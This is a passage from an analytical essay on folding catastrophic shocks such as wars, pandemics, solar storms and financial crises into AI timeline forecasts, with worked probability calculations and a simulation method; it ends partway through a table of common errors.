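The rows overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. A biological weapon that an AI invented and an army used in a world war would count in at least three of them. The exercise was also fairly informal. The summary table puts the chance of a deadly war at 23%, while the detailed notes put it at 25%, and a commenter under the forum copy of Samotsvety's post described the work as "pretty casual".

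Deaths are a poor guide to delays in AI, so the table is more useful for showing how much the answers depend on a few inputs.

The forecasters put the chance of a solar storm at least as strong as the one in 1859 at 4.1% to 11.3% per decade, and the chance that such a storm would kill a million people at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Treating both ranges as 90% intervals of lognormal distributions and multiplying them gives 0.00066% to 0.71%, which matches the range in the table. The top of that range is more than a thousand times the bottom, and nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about the death toll.

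That combined curve has a median of about 0.02% and a mean of 0.2%, the figure in the table. The mean is the right figure for the overall chance of the event, but it depends heavily on the worst case. If the forecasters had capped the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the mean would have fallen tenfold.

The asteroid estimate also depends on a doubtful input. Half of the estimate comes from assuming that an asteroid like the one that exploded over Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908 arrives every 300 years. The National Academies put the interval for a 50-meter asteroid at 1,500 years, which would reduce that half to a fifth of its size.

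The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used much higher thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and it is the source of the pandemic forecasts that Clancy converted into yearly rates. A summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates for catastrophes that humans do not cause:

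| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

These figures presumably leave out disease, because in a separate survey the participants gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

The first row implies a rate of about 0.0003% a year until 2030 and about 0.0006% a year from 2030 to 2050. This doubling more likely reflects people's inability to reliably tell 0.003% from 0.006% than a real increase in risk. The danger from asteroids and volcanoes will not double in 2030, although growing dependence on electricity might raise the risk from solar storms a little.

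### Why scoring barely helps

Forecasters normally find out how good they are by keeping score. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score on each question is the logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to what actually happened. Suppose that the true chance of each event on a list is 0.1%, and that one forecaster always says 0.1% while another always says 1%. On average, the first forecaster gains this much on the second per question:

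0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) = −0.00230 + 0.00904 = 0.00674

If an observer starts with no preference, a lead of ln(20), or about 3.00, corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 that the first forecaster is better. Dividing 3.00 by 0.00674 gives about 445 questions. If the true chance were 5%, about six questions would be enough to tell a forecaster who says 5% from one who says 50%, although their forecasts also differ by a factor of ten.

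Even 445 questions might not show which forecaster is better. There is a 64% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the odds are about 56 to 1 in favor of the better forecaster. If one event happens, the odds are less than 6 to 1. There is a 7% chance that two or more happen, and the score then favors the forecaster whose probabilities were off by a factor of ten.

The questions also have to be independent. Asking whether a pandemic will close factories in each of 50 countries is close to asking one question. A forecaster who gave yearly odds on six unrelated hazards would need about 74 years to answer 445 questions.

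The tournament's results so far do not test its estimates of natural catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025, and those concerned AI, energy, carbon capture and weapons. For dates after 2030, the organizers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Their advantage may reflect good judgment or just familiarity with the group.

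Even on ordinary questions, scores can fail to show which forecasters are better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

AI forecasters could answer thousands of questions cheaply, but questions about a shock's effect on AI are conditional, meaning they are about what would follow if the shock occurred. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. They have probably improved since.

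### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Without a useful score, a reader has to judge the argument behind an estimate. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual chance is

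P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The second half of the formula, which covers the possibility that the report is wrong, then contributes one in a million. That is almost all of the total chance, which is about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate.

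Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can be fatal. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

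Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may misrepresent the situation, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. The chance that the whole argument is sound is therefore

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If the three chances are 99%, 90% and 98%, the argument has a 13% chance of failing somewhere.

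Research on gray swans itself contains errors. The magnetic storms of 1859 and 1921 had already exceeded one estimated upper limit for such storms. In one table, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed the chance of avoiding a pandemic as the chance of having one.

Some published probabilities are so small that they can't be taken at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one in a trillion chance of a relevant mistake in such a calculation would matter far more than the calculated probability.

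Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be far higher. Errors in estimates near 50% can go either way. They also argue that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them fail, in reply to the objection that no argument could ever be good enough because each might be flawed. For example, deposits on land and sulfur in ice cores give partly independent estimates of how often large eruptions happen, so their rough agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two studies of the same deposits.

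For AI timelines, the correction matters less than it first appears to. Take the central estimate of 0.0002% a year for an asteroid impact that disrupts AI. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong, and the true rate would then be 0.1%, the estimate becomes

0.99 × 0.0002% + 0.01 × 0.1% = 0.0012%

That is six times the original figure, but still too small to move a timeline noticeably. Someone trying to prevent human extinction should care about the difference, because the stakes are much higher. A forecaster's time is better spent on the weaker assumptions behind the larger estimates, such as that one in ten major earthquakes in western Taiwan would stop chip production for months.

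### Survivorship bias

The historical record could also be misleading because only survivors can examine it. If an asteroid had killed all our ancestors, we would not exist, so any record we examine will show no such event, however dangerous the world has been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that records therefore understate the rate of the largest catastrophes, especially in the recent past.

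Others think survivorship bias is small or does not exist. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years if the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, and about a 10% chance if it were 1 in 87,000. They concluded that the bias was unlikely to affect these limits on the extinction rate much.

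Teruji Thomas rejects the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias, arguing that our existence counts as evidence about how safe the world is. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, people are more likely to exist now if the world is fairly safe.

This dispute hardly affects AI forecasts, because much of the risk to AI progress comes from events roughly the size of the 1859 storm, the eruption of Tambora and the 1918 influenza, which many people survived and described. The more serious limitation is that people have only recently come to depend on the things these hazards damage. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* points out that solar storms posed essentially no risk for most of human history because there were no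 power grids to disrupt. Humanity's survival through 200,000 years of storms therefore provides no evidence about how a modern grid would cope.

The AI industry's own record is much too short to make up for this. If no disruption has delayed AI by more than a month or two since 2019, that rules out very little, because even a hazard rate of 43% a year would leave a 5% chance of seven years without such a disruption.

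### Taleb and Tetlock on tail probabilities

Taleb thinks a probability is often the wrong thing to ask for. His main opponent on this question is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters. They co-wrote a paper in 2013 about the difference between predicting whether an event will happen and being exposed to its consequences, but their disagreement later sharpened.

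A power law illustrates Taleb's objection. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance of exceeding some level of damage. Disasters that exceed it cause, on average, twice that much damage if the power law's exponent is 2, and eleven times as much if it is 1.1. A forecaster could get the 1% exactly right in both cases and still not know how much insurance to buy. The curve that Marani and colleagues fitted to epidemics has an exponent of about 0.7, which makes the average infinite unless something, such as the size of the world's population, limits the damage.

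Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argued that forecasting tournaments reward people for answering yes-or-no questions, while in fields like pandemics nearly all the harm comes from a few extreme events. Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in 2022 that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better judgments, which required questions that resolved quickly, and were never meant to estimate such extremes. They also asked how Taleb could justify expensive precautions without making probability judgments himself. A company that pays $1 million a year to avoid a $1 billion loss is acting as though that loss has at least a 0.1% chance of happening each year, unless the company is very averse to risk.

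Tetlock and his co-authors conceded that it was unclear how much their methods improve estimates of rare events. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback is slow.

Taleb is right that nobody can verify a tail probability of 0.1%, and the 445 questions show why. But a timeline forecaster needs to know less than an insurer does, because whether AI reaches a milestone by 2035 is a yes-or-no question. If a shock in 2033 makes AI miss that date, the answer is no whether the delay lasts five years or fifty. Forecasters can therefore use rough probabilities to find a median, as long as they try several values. Rough probabilities are much less reliable for calculating an average delay, which a few enormous shocks could dominate.

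### Shocks nobody listed

Samotsvety's forecasters gave "the unexpected" a 21% chance of killing a million people in a year, almost as high as the chance they gave war or a natural pandemic. Four of them answered this question, with estimates from 15% to 30%. One found it funny that the category ranked so high after they had tried to list everything that could go wrong.

That 21% covers everything missing from the list, not only events that nobody can imagine. The forecasters said they had run out of energy before estimating some familiar dangers, including famine. A very deadly earthquake, or a repeat of the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people, would therefore count as unexpected.

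The tournament's overall risk estimates were also higher than the sum of its estimates for separate causes. Superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while their figures for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and non-human causes add up to about 8%. For extinction, the overall estimate was 1%, and the separate causes add up to less than half of that. Unlisted causes may explain part of these gaps, but medians of lopsided estimates often add up to less than the median of the total, and the disease figures came from a separate survey.

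For AI, the most likely unlisted shocks probably wouldn't kill anyone. One Samotsvety forecaster put the chance of a financial crisis within ten years at 15%, but the group thought a crisis that killed a million people in a year was very unlikely. A milder crisis could still stop investors from paying for data centers. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com crash, and by about 9% in 2009, after the 2008 financial crisis.

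Governments and courts can also interrupt AI development. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). It had already stopped selling them to China. The halt would slow companies in those countries, but it might speed up American developers if they received the chips instead. Anthropic has begun paying authors from a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but the settlement did not stop it from training models. A court order to withdraw every model trained on disputed text would do far more damage.

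A technical shock could come from something that nearly every developer uses. Ord and colleagues cite an arithmetic flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which affected 3 to 5 million chips in the 1990s. A flaw in a leading AI chip that appeared only under heavy use could force companies to replace the chip or run it more slowly, and they might have to repeat experiments whose results they no longer trusted.

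Any rate for such a mixed category will be rough, but leaving it out amounts to using a rate of zero. There have been two large financial crises since 2000, which implies a rate of about 7% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 27%. If three in ten crises disrupted AI development, the yearly risk would be about 2%. No legal or technical shock has stopped AI development for months since the current approach to AI took off in 2012, so the estimate of 1% a year for both together is a judgment. The total is 3% a year, and anything from 1% to 8% is defensible. This total excludes crises caused by a war or another listed hazard, and slowdowns that governments or companies choose for safety.

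The central delay estimate below assumes that compute growth halves for a year, and the high estimate assumes that a long slump cuts that growth by two-thirds for three years.

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly rate of an unlisted shock that disrupts AI development | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Delay if it happens | 1 month | 6 months | 2 years |

### How forecasters adjust for unknowns

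Forecasters also have to allow for mistakes in their models of AI itself. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Eli Lifland chose 2030 instead, mainly because of unknown unknowns. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. He again forecast a later date than the model's, but the gap was smaller because the group had tested its new model more thoroughly.

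In the same update Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. Besides cutting its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, he cut its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The formula from Ord and colleagues gives one way to interpret these numbers. They are what someone would get by giving the model an 80% chance of being right and assuming that, if it is wrong, the chance of an automated coder is 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

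0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Halstead did not describe his reasoning this way, but writing out the adjustment makes it easier to question. A reader who thinks a wrong model is as likely to be too slow as too fast would use figures higher than 20% and 40%, and might barely change the forecast.

Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model after three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date. Such agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the methods are independent. All three fed into the same larger model, and Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for each, so a shared flaw could have shifted all three dates.

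The group had good reason to expect more mistakes, because its model had until recently left out the time companies need to retrain their AI systems after finding better algorithms. This made very fast progress look too likely. The update warns that the model may have similar omissions nobody in the group has thought of yet.

### The record of AI forecasts

Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments both made AI arrive later, but most of the recent forecasts had already underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

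| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters on METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
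| Over 1,000 AI researchers on a major unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the largest miss. In December 2024, the researchers' median forecast was that AI would take about three decades to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each). It took less than two years. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Even in the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

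Todd attributes his errors partly to a speed-up in AI progress that began in 2024. He did not know whether it would last, so he often made predictions halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread the early benchmark scores. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%.

The same record also includes overestimates of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Other forecasts were accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd and most others also correctly expected little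 effect on employment or economic growth so far.

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology on the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

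Most of the missed benchmark forecasts have a common cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to dozens and shouldn't each count as a separate reason to expect AI sooner. Forecasters have also had time to adjust. Todd says his predictions became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. And AI solving mathematics problems sooner than expected is only partial evidence about milestones such as doing every job better than people.

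Still, after those 18 months, it is hard to defend an allowance for unknowns that only makes the forecast later. A forecaster can widen the undisrupted forecast in both directions by multiplying and dividing the median time remaining by the same factor. Suppose that in December 2026 the median for a milestone is four years away, with an 80% interval of two to eight years, a factor of two on each side. Increasing the factor to three moves the early end from December 2028 to April 2028 and the late end from December 2034 to December 2038, while the median stays at December 2030.

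A factor of three is not extreme in this record. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, at least four years later, but it reached 94% in about 13 months. Forecasters should add shocks such as earthquakes and financial crises in a separate, later step, because these mostly extend the late side of the forecast and would otherwise hide how uncertain the early side is.

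## Combine the shocks with a timeline forecast

Multiplying a forecast by the chance of avoiding every shock is the quickest way to combine them, but it usually exaggerates the shocks' effect. A shock can delay a milestone only if it comes before the milestone, and a delay of a few months rarely pushes a milestone past a deadline that is years away. A simulation can account for both the timing of shocks and the length of the delays.

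### Five ways to miss 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the fullest published attempt to combine shocks with a timeline in their 2023 forecast of transformative AGI by 2043. They multiplied the chances of five technical steps, such as finding the right algorithms and building enough chips, by the chances of avoiding five kinds of "derailment".

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Where the figure comes from |
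| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 70% | A 40% chance of a severe war, and a 75% chance that it causes a miss |
| Pandemics | 90% | A 5% chance of a miss from natural pandemics and 5% from engineered ones |
| Depression | 95% | A 10% chance of a depression in 20 years, and a 50% chance that it causes a miss |
| Regulation | 70% | Judgment |
| AI-caused delay | 90% | Judgment that early AGI might slow progress or warn people to slow down |

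The chance of avoiding all five is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 38%

The technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, so the overall estimate is 0.4%.

The war figure depends mostly on Taiwan. In 2021 six superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which comes to 36% over 15 years at a constant rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards roughly 30% for a Taiwan war and 10% for a global war, then settled on 40% overall because a rival might attack a country that was close to AGI. The first two figures already combine to between 30% and 40%, depending on how much the two wars overlap, so the increase they call substantial is at most 10 percentage points.

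For depressions, they counted one event in about 200 years, or 0.5% a year. The Great Depression was the only downturn they found that clearly slowed technological progress in the United States. Patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. An estimate based on a single event is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8% a year.

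One commenter also criticized their assumption that half of depressions would cause a miss, and thought that about one in ten financial crises would seriously derail AGI, because scientific publishing, growth in the size of AI models and improvement in chess programs had not visibly slowed after past crises. Those crises were much milder than the Great Depression, though, and AI developers now depend far more on outside investment. The rate of about 2% a year estimated earlier for financial crises that disrupt AI is higher than 0.5% because it includes crises that delay AI by only a few months.

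### The objections

Some online commenters thought the paper counted overlapping causes separately. One pointed to the chain from the First World War through the Great Depression to the Second World War, and suggested grouping all delays into one category. A co-author answered that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. He added that anyone forecasting a single category would still have to start from the rates of its separate causes.

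The critic is right that the causes overlap, but the overall estimate would be very low even if they overlapped completely. If all five derailments happened only in the same possible futures, the chance of avoiding them would be 70%, the lowest of the five figures, and the estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

Timing is a more serious problem. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of being completed by 2043, in the cases where they are, they will probably be completed just before the deadline. A war or pandemic that had to come afterwards would have little time to do harm, so another critic argued that the 62% chance of derailment was far too high.

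The reply was that derailments happen on the way to transformative AGI, not after it. On this reading, the paper first estimates the chance of success with no derailment, then the chance that no derailment prevents it. This structure is sound, but it doesn't fit all of the paper's reasoning. Some of the estimated risk of war and engineered pandemics assumes that AGI already exists or is close, which would be true for only part of the 20 years.

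The same critic noted that one of the technical steps is a massive expansion of chip production. If that had happened, losing Taiwan might matter much less. The author accepted that the paper's odds might be too high for this reason. The objection is weaker for milestones due in the next few years, since TSMC is still building far more plants in Taiwan than in Arizona.

### Shorter timelines and the paper's technical assumptions

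Expert forecasts of AGI have moved from around mid-century towards the near term over the past five years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A shorter timeline leaves less time for a shock to occur before AGI, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tell readers with five- or ten-year timelines to use much smaller probabilities of derailment.

Leaving out the two kinds of deliberate slowdown, the chance that no war, pandemic or depression causes a miss is 60% over 20 years. If the risk is constant, the chance over five years is roughly 0.60^(5/20), or 88%, so the risk of a miss falls from 40% to about 12%.

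Their own estimate for 2100 follows the same logic. They give an 84% chance of avoiding a miss from these three causes, because over such a long period AI development would usually have decades to recover.

The paper's technical assumptions have not held up well, at least for mental work. The step it rated least likely, at 16%, was that running an AGI equivalent to one person would cost less than $25 an hour. Using METR's data, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* finds that time horizons still double about every three months when AI spending is capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost. So cost has not been the main obstacle on software tasks.

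Open-ended research is a harder test of whether AI is cheaper than people. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) defines that term as the amount of spending at which humans and AI make the same progress. AI is better value below that amount, and people are better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates of $0 to $3,300 for six models trying to speed up already highly optimized work. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each extra 1% of speed. METR considers that human figure very uncertain, but the result suggests that AI could be cheap for defined tasks while people remained better value for long research projects.

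Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave a 46% chance that the world would build enough chips and power plants. They doubted that one company could raise $100 billion to $1 trillion for a speculative project, but the whole industry may soon invest more than $1 trillion a year in data centers. They assumed that AI would not greatly speed up its own development before it became transformative. That assumption looks weaker since METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing twice as fast as before. The need for cheap, capable robots is still an obstacle to automating nearly all work, but many milestones, including an automated coder, don't require robots.

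The regulation figure has held up better. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. A 30% chance that governments slow AI past a deadline does not seem too high.

Someone who now gave each technical step a 90% chance would get 59% for all five. Multiplying by the paper's 38% would then give 22%, so the derailment figures would lower the forecast more than all the technical doubts combined. That person needs a better way to account for shocks than a single multiplication.

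### The simulation

Each run of the simulation produces one possible history:

1. Draw a date for the milestone from the undisrupted forecast.
2. Draw a date for the next shock of each kind from its yearly rate.
3. If a shock comes before the milestone, draw a delay and move the milestone later. If the milestone comes first, leave it alone.
4. Check whether another shock comes before the new date.
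5. Repeat thousands of times, and count the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by the deadline.

For the first step, a forecaster can use a published curve or a simple model. Lifland and colleagues describe a model based on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, his corrected figure from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. A simulation draws all three inputs at random in each run.

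To choose a shock's date, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates a wait of −ln(u)/λ years. At a yearly rate (λ) of 2%, the shock comes after about five years if u is 0.9 and after about 35 years if u is 0.5.

Halstead already edits simulated runs in a similar way. To allow for bottlenecks that the group's model leaves out, he gives each run a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months between an automated coder and AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Adding a solar storm or a war to each run would take little extra work.

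### A worked example

Suppose the undisrupted chance of reaching a milestone within T years is 50%, spread evenly over the period. A shock has a yearly rate λ of 2%, and at most one occurs. With a delay so long that any shock before the milestone causes a miss, the milestone arrives in time only if no shock comes first:

P = ∫₀ᵀ (0.5/T) e^(−λt) dt = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With a shorter delay of D years, a shock causes a miss only if the milestone was due in the last D years before the deadline. The chance becomes

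P = 0.5 − ∫ (0.5/T) (1 − e^(−λt)) dt, with t running from T − D to T

| | Over 4 years | Over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shocks | 50% | 50% |
| 3-year delay | 48.2% | 47.7% |
| Very long delay | 48.1% | 41.2% |

Over four years, the length of the delay hardly matters. A three-year delay pushes the milestone past the end of that period unless it was due in the first year, and a shock is unlikely to come before a milestone due that early.

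Over 20 years, a three-year delay can cause a miss only if the milestone was due in the last three. For those milestones, the average chance that a shock comes before the milestone is about 31%, compared with 5% for milestones due in the last three years of the shorter case. That is about six times as high, but the chance that the milestone falls in any particular year is a fifth as high. These differences nearly cancel, so the loss is again about two percentage points. A very long delay can also cause a miss for milestones due earlier, such as in years 5, 10 and 15, so the loss is nine points.

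For short delays and low rates, the chance falls by about 0.5 × λ × D, whatever the length of the period. The median date, however, moves more when the period is longer. If the curve continues at the same slope, losing two percentage points moves the median later by about two months in the four-year case and by more than nine months in the 20-year case.

### Using the estimated rates

Multiplying a hazard's yearly rate by the delay it causes gives the average delay for each year that AI development is exposed to it. The first seven rows of the table use the central estimates from the earlier sections.

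| Shock | Yearly rate | Delay | Average delay per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid impact | 0.0002% | 2 years | 2 minutes |
| Eruption | 0.05% | 4 months | 1.5 hours |
| Extreme weather | 0.1% | 2 months | 1.5 hours |
| Solar storm | 0.1% | 3 months | 2 hours |
| Earthquake | 0.4% | 3 months | 9 hours |
| Pandemic | 0.4% | 6 months | 18 hours |
| Unlisted shock | 3% | 6 months | 5.5 days |
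| War over Taiwan | 5% | 18 months | 27 days |

The war rate is about half the 11% implied by market prices, because those prices may have been too high. An 18-month delay is equivalent to losing three-quarters of compute growth for two years. Both figures are judgments, and they matter more than any of the figures in the rows above them.

With the same even 50% forecast as before, allowing repeated shocks but only one war, the results are:

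| Shocks included | Chance within 4 years | Chance within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six named hazards, central estimates | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Those and unlisted shocks, low estimates | Almost 50% | Almost 50% |
| Those and unlisted shocks, central estimates | 49% | 49% |
| Those and unlisted shocks, high estimates | 42% | 40% |
| Central estimates plus a war (5% a year, 18 months) | 46% | 47% |
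| Central estimates plus a war (11% a year, 4 years) | 40% | 41% |

Solar storms, asteroids, eruptions, pandemics, earthquakes and extreme weather together lower the forecast by only about a fifth of a percentage point. Most of the risk comes from war, financial crises and other shocks caused by people. The high estimates lower the forecast by eight to ten points, but they require every rate and delay to be at the top of its range at once. The final row is also hard to believe over 20 years, because the market prices extended only to the end of 2029.

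A simulation should draw each rate and delay from its range instead of using the central value. If the low and high estimates mark the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution whose median is the central estimate, the average delay from everything except war rises from 7 days a year to about 14. The chance falls to 48% instead of 49%. A few runs with frequent shocks and long delays cause most of the difference.

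After adjusting for unknowns, Halstead puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, an average rise of four points a year. Under the same central estimates and 5% war rate, shocks between December 2026 and January 2035 would cause an average delay of about nine months. That delay would lower his 80% by roughly three points, much less than the ten points he had already subtracted from the model's result.

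A fixed delay is too long when a shock strikes just before the milestone. If compute growth halves for a year, the full delay is six months, but a milestone that was three months away when the shock struck would slip by only about three. A careful simulation adds the delay gradually over the course of the slowdown.

### Linked shocks

One shock can cause another, so drawing them independently misstates how often they occur together. Suppose a war and a financial crisis each have a 20% chance of happening during the forecast period. If they are independent, there is a 36% chance of at least one and a 4% chance of both. If a crisis follows 60% of wars but its overall chance is still 20%, the chance of at least one falls to 28% and the chance of both rises to 12%.

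Treating linked shocks as independent overstates the chance of at least some disruption and understates the chance of very bad disruption. This makes a miss look too likely when a milestone is due just before the deadline. If only a delay of several years would cause a miss, the same mistake can leave out most of the risk.

To fix this, the program should first sample whether a war happens in each run and, if so, whether that war sets off a crisis. The separate rate for crises should cover only those with other causes, as the rate for unlisted shocks does. A war over Iran might similarly raise the chance of a war over Taiwan for a few years.

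Overlapping delays should not simply add up. If a war halves compute growth for two years, the delay is 12 months. If a crisis also halves the remaining growth over the same two years, a quarter of the original growth is left, so the total delay is 18 months rather than the 24 that adding two separate delays would give.

Some uncertainties also affect every shock at once. If AI progress depends on compute only half as much as the main model assumes, the delays from lost chips and lost electricity both shrink. The program should sample the strength of that dependence once per run and use it for every shock, because sampling it separately for each would make the total delay look more certain than it is.

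### Rates that rise with AI capability

Better AI could raise the risk of both a preemptive war and an engineered pandemic. If so, their rates should depend on how capable AI is in each run, not on the date.

Suppose the yearly risk of war is 2% until AI alarms a rival government, and 6% afterwards. Putting the sum of the yearly rates into the hazard-rate formula gives the last column.

| Milestone due | Years at 2% | Years at 6% | Chance that war comes first |
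| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 4 years | 2 | 2 | 15% |
| After 16 years | 14 | 2 | 33% |
| After 16 years | 8 | 8 | 47% |

The length of the dangerous period matters as much as the total wait. Applying the 6% rate to all 16 years would give 62%. The timing objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is that their paper makes this mistake, because it estimates the risk for a 20-year period while relying partly on AGI being close.

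### Shocks that bring AI forward

The same paper has separate steps for events that delay AI but none for events that speed it up. One critic proposed adding the latter as "rerailments", and gave a 5% chance each to an international race, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom. The chance of at least one is 14%. Since the paper puts the chance of being on track at only 1%, nearly all of that 14% is added to the result, which rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each event had only a 1% chance, the result would still be more than 3%. The author agreed that including such events was very reasonable.

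The calculation assumes that one boom could make up a delay of decades. The critic accepted that if AI is usually far behind schedule, making it late is easier than getting it back on schedule. A simulation avoids this problem because a helpful shock brings the milestone forward by a specified number of years, which may or may not be enough to make up the delay.

A single event can either delay AI or speed it up. Another commenter guessed there was a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, with a higher chance if the war began by about 2030. At the 5% war rate over 20 years, if 80% of wars delay AI by 18 months and 20% bring it forward by a year, the loss from war falls from 2.3 points to about 1.5. This assumes that the undisrupted curve keeps the same slope just after the deadline. The program must include the part of the curve beyond the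 deadline, because a shock that speeds up AI can bring forward milestones that would otherwise have come too late.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in combining shocks with a timeline are visible in the result. The percentages in the table come from the worked example with a 2% rate.

| Error | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Adding shocks to a forecast that already includes them | The forecaster's written reasons already mention war or pandemics |
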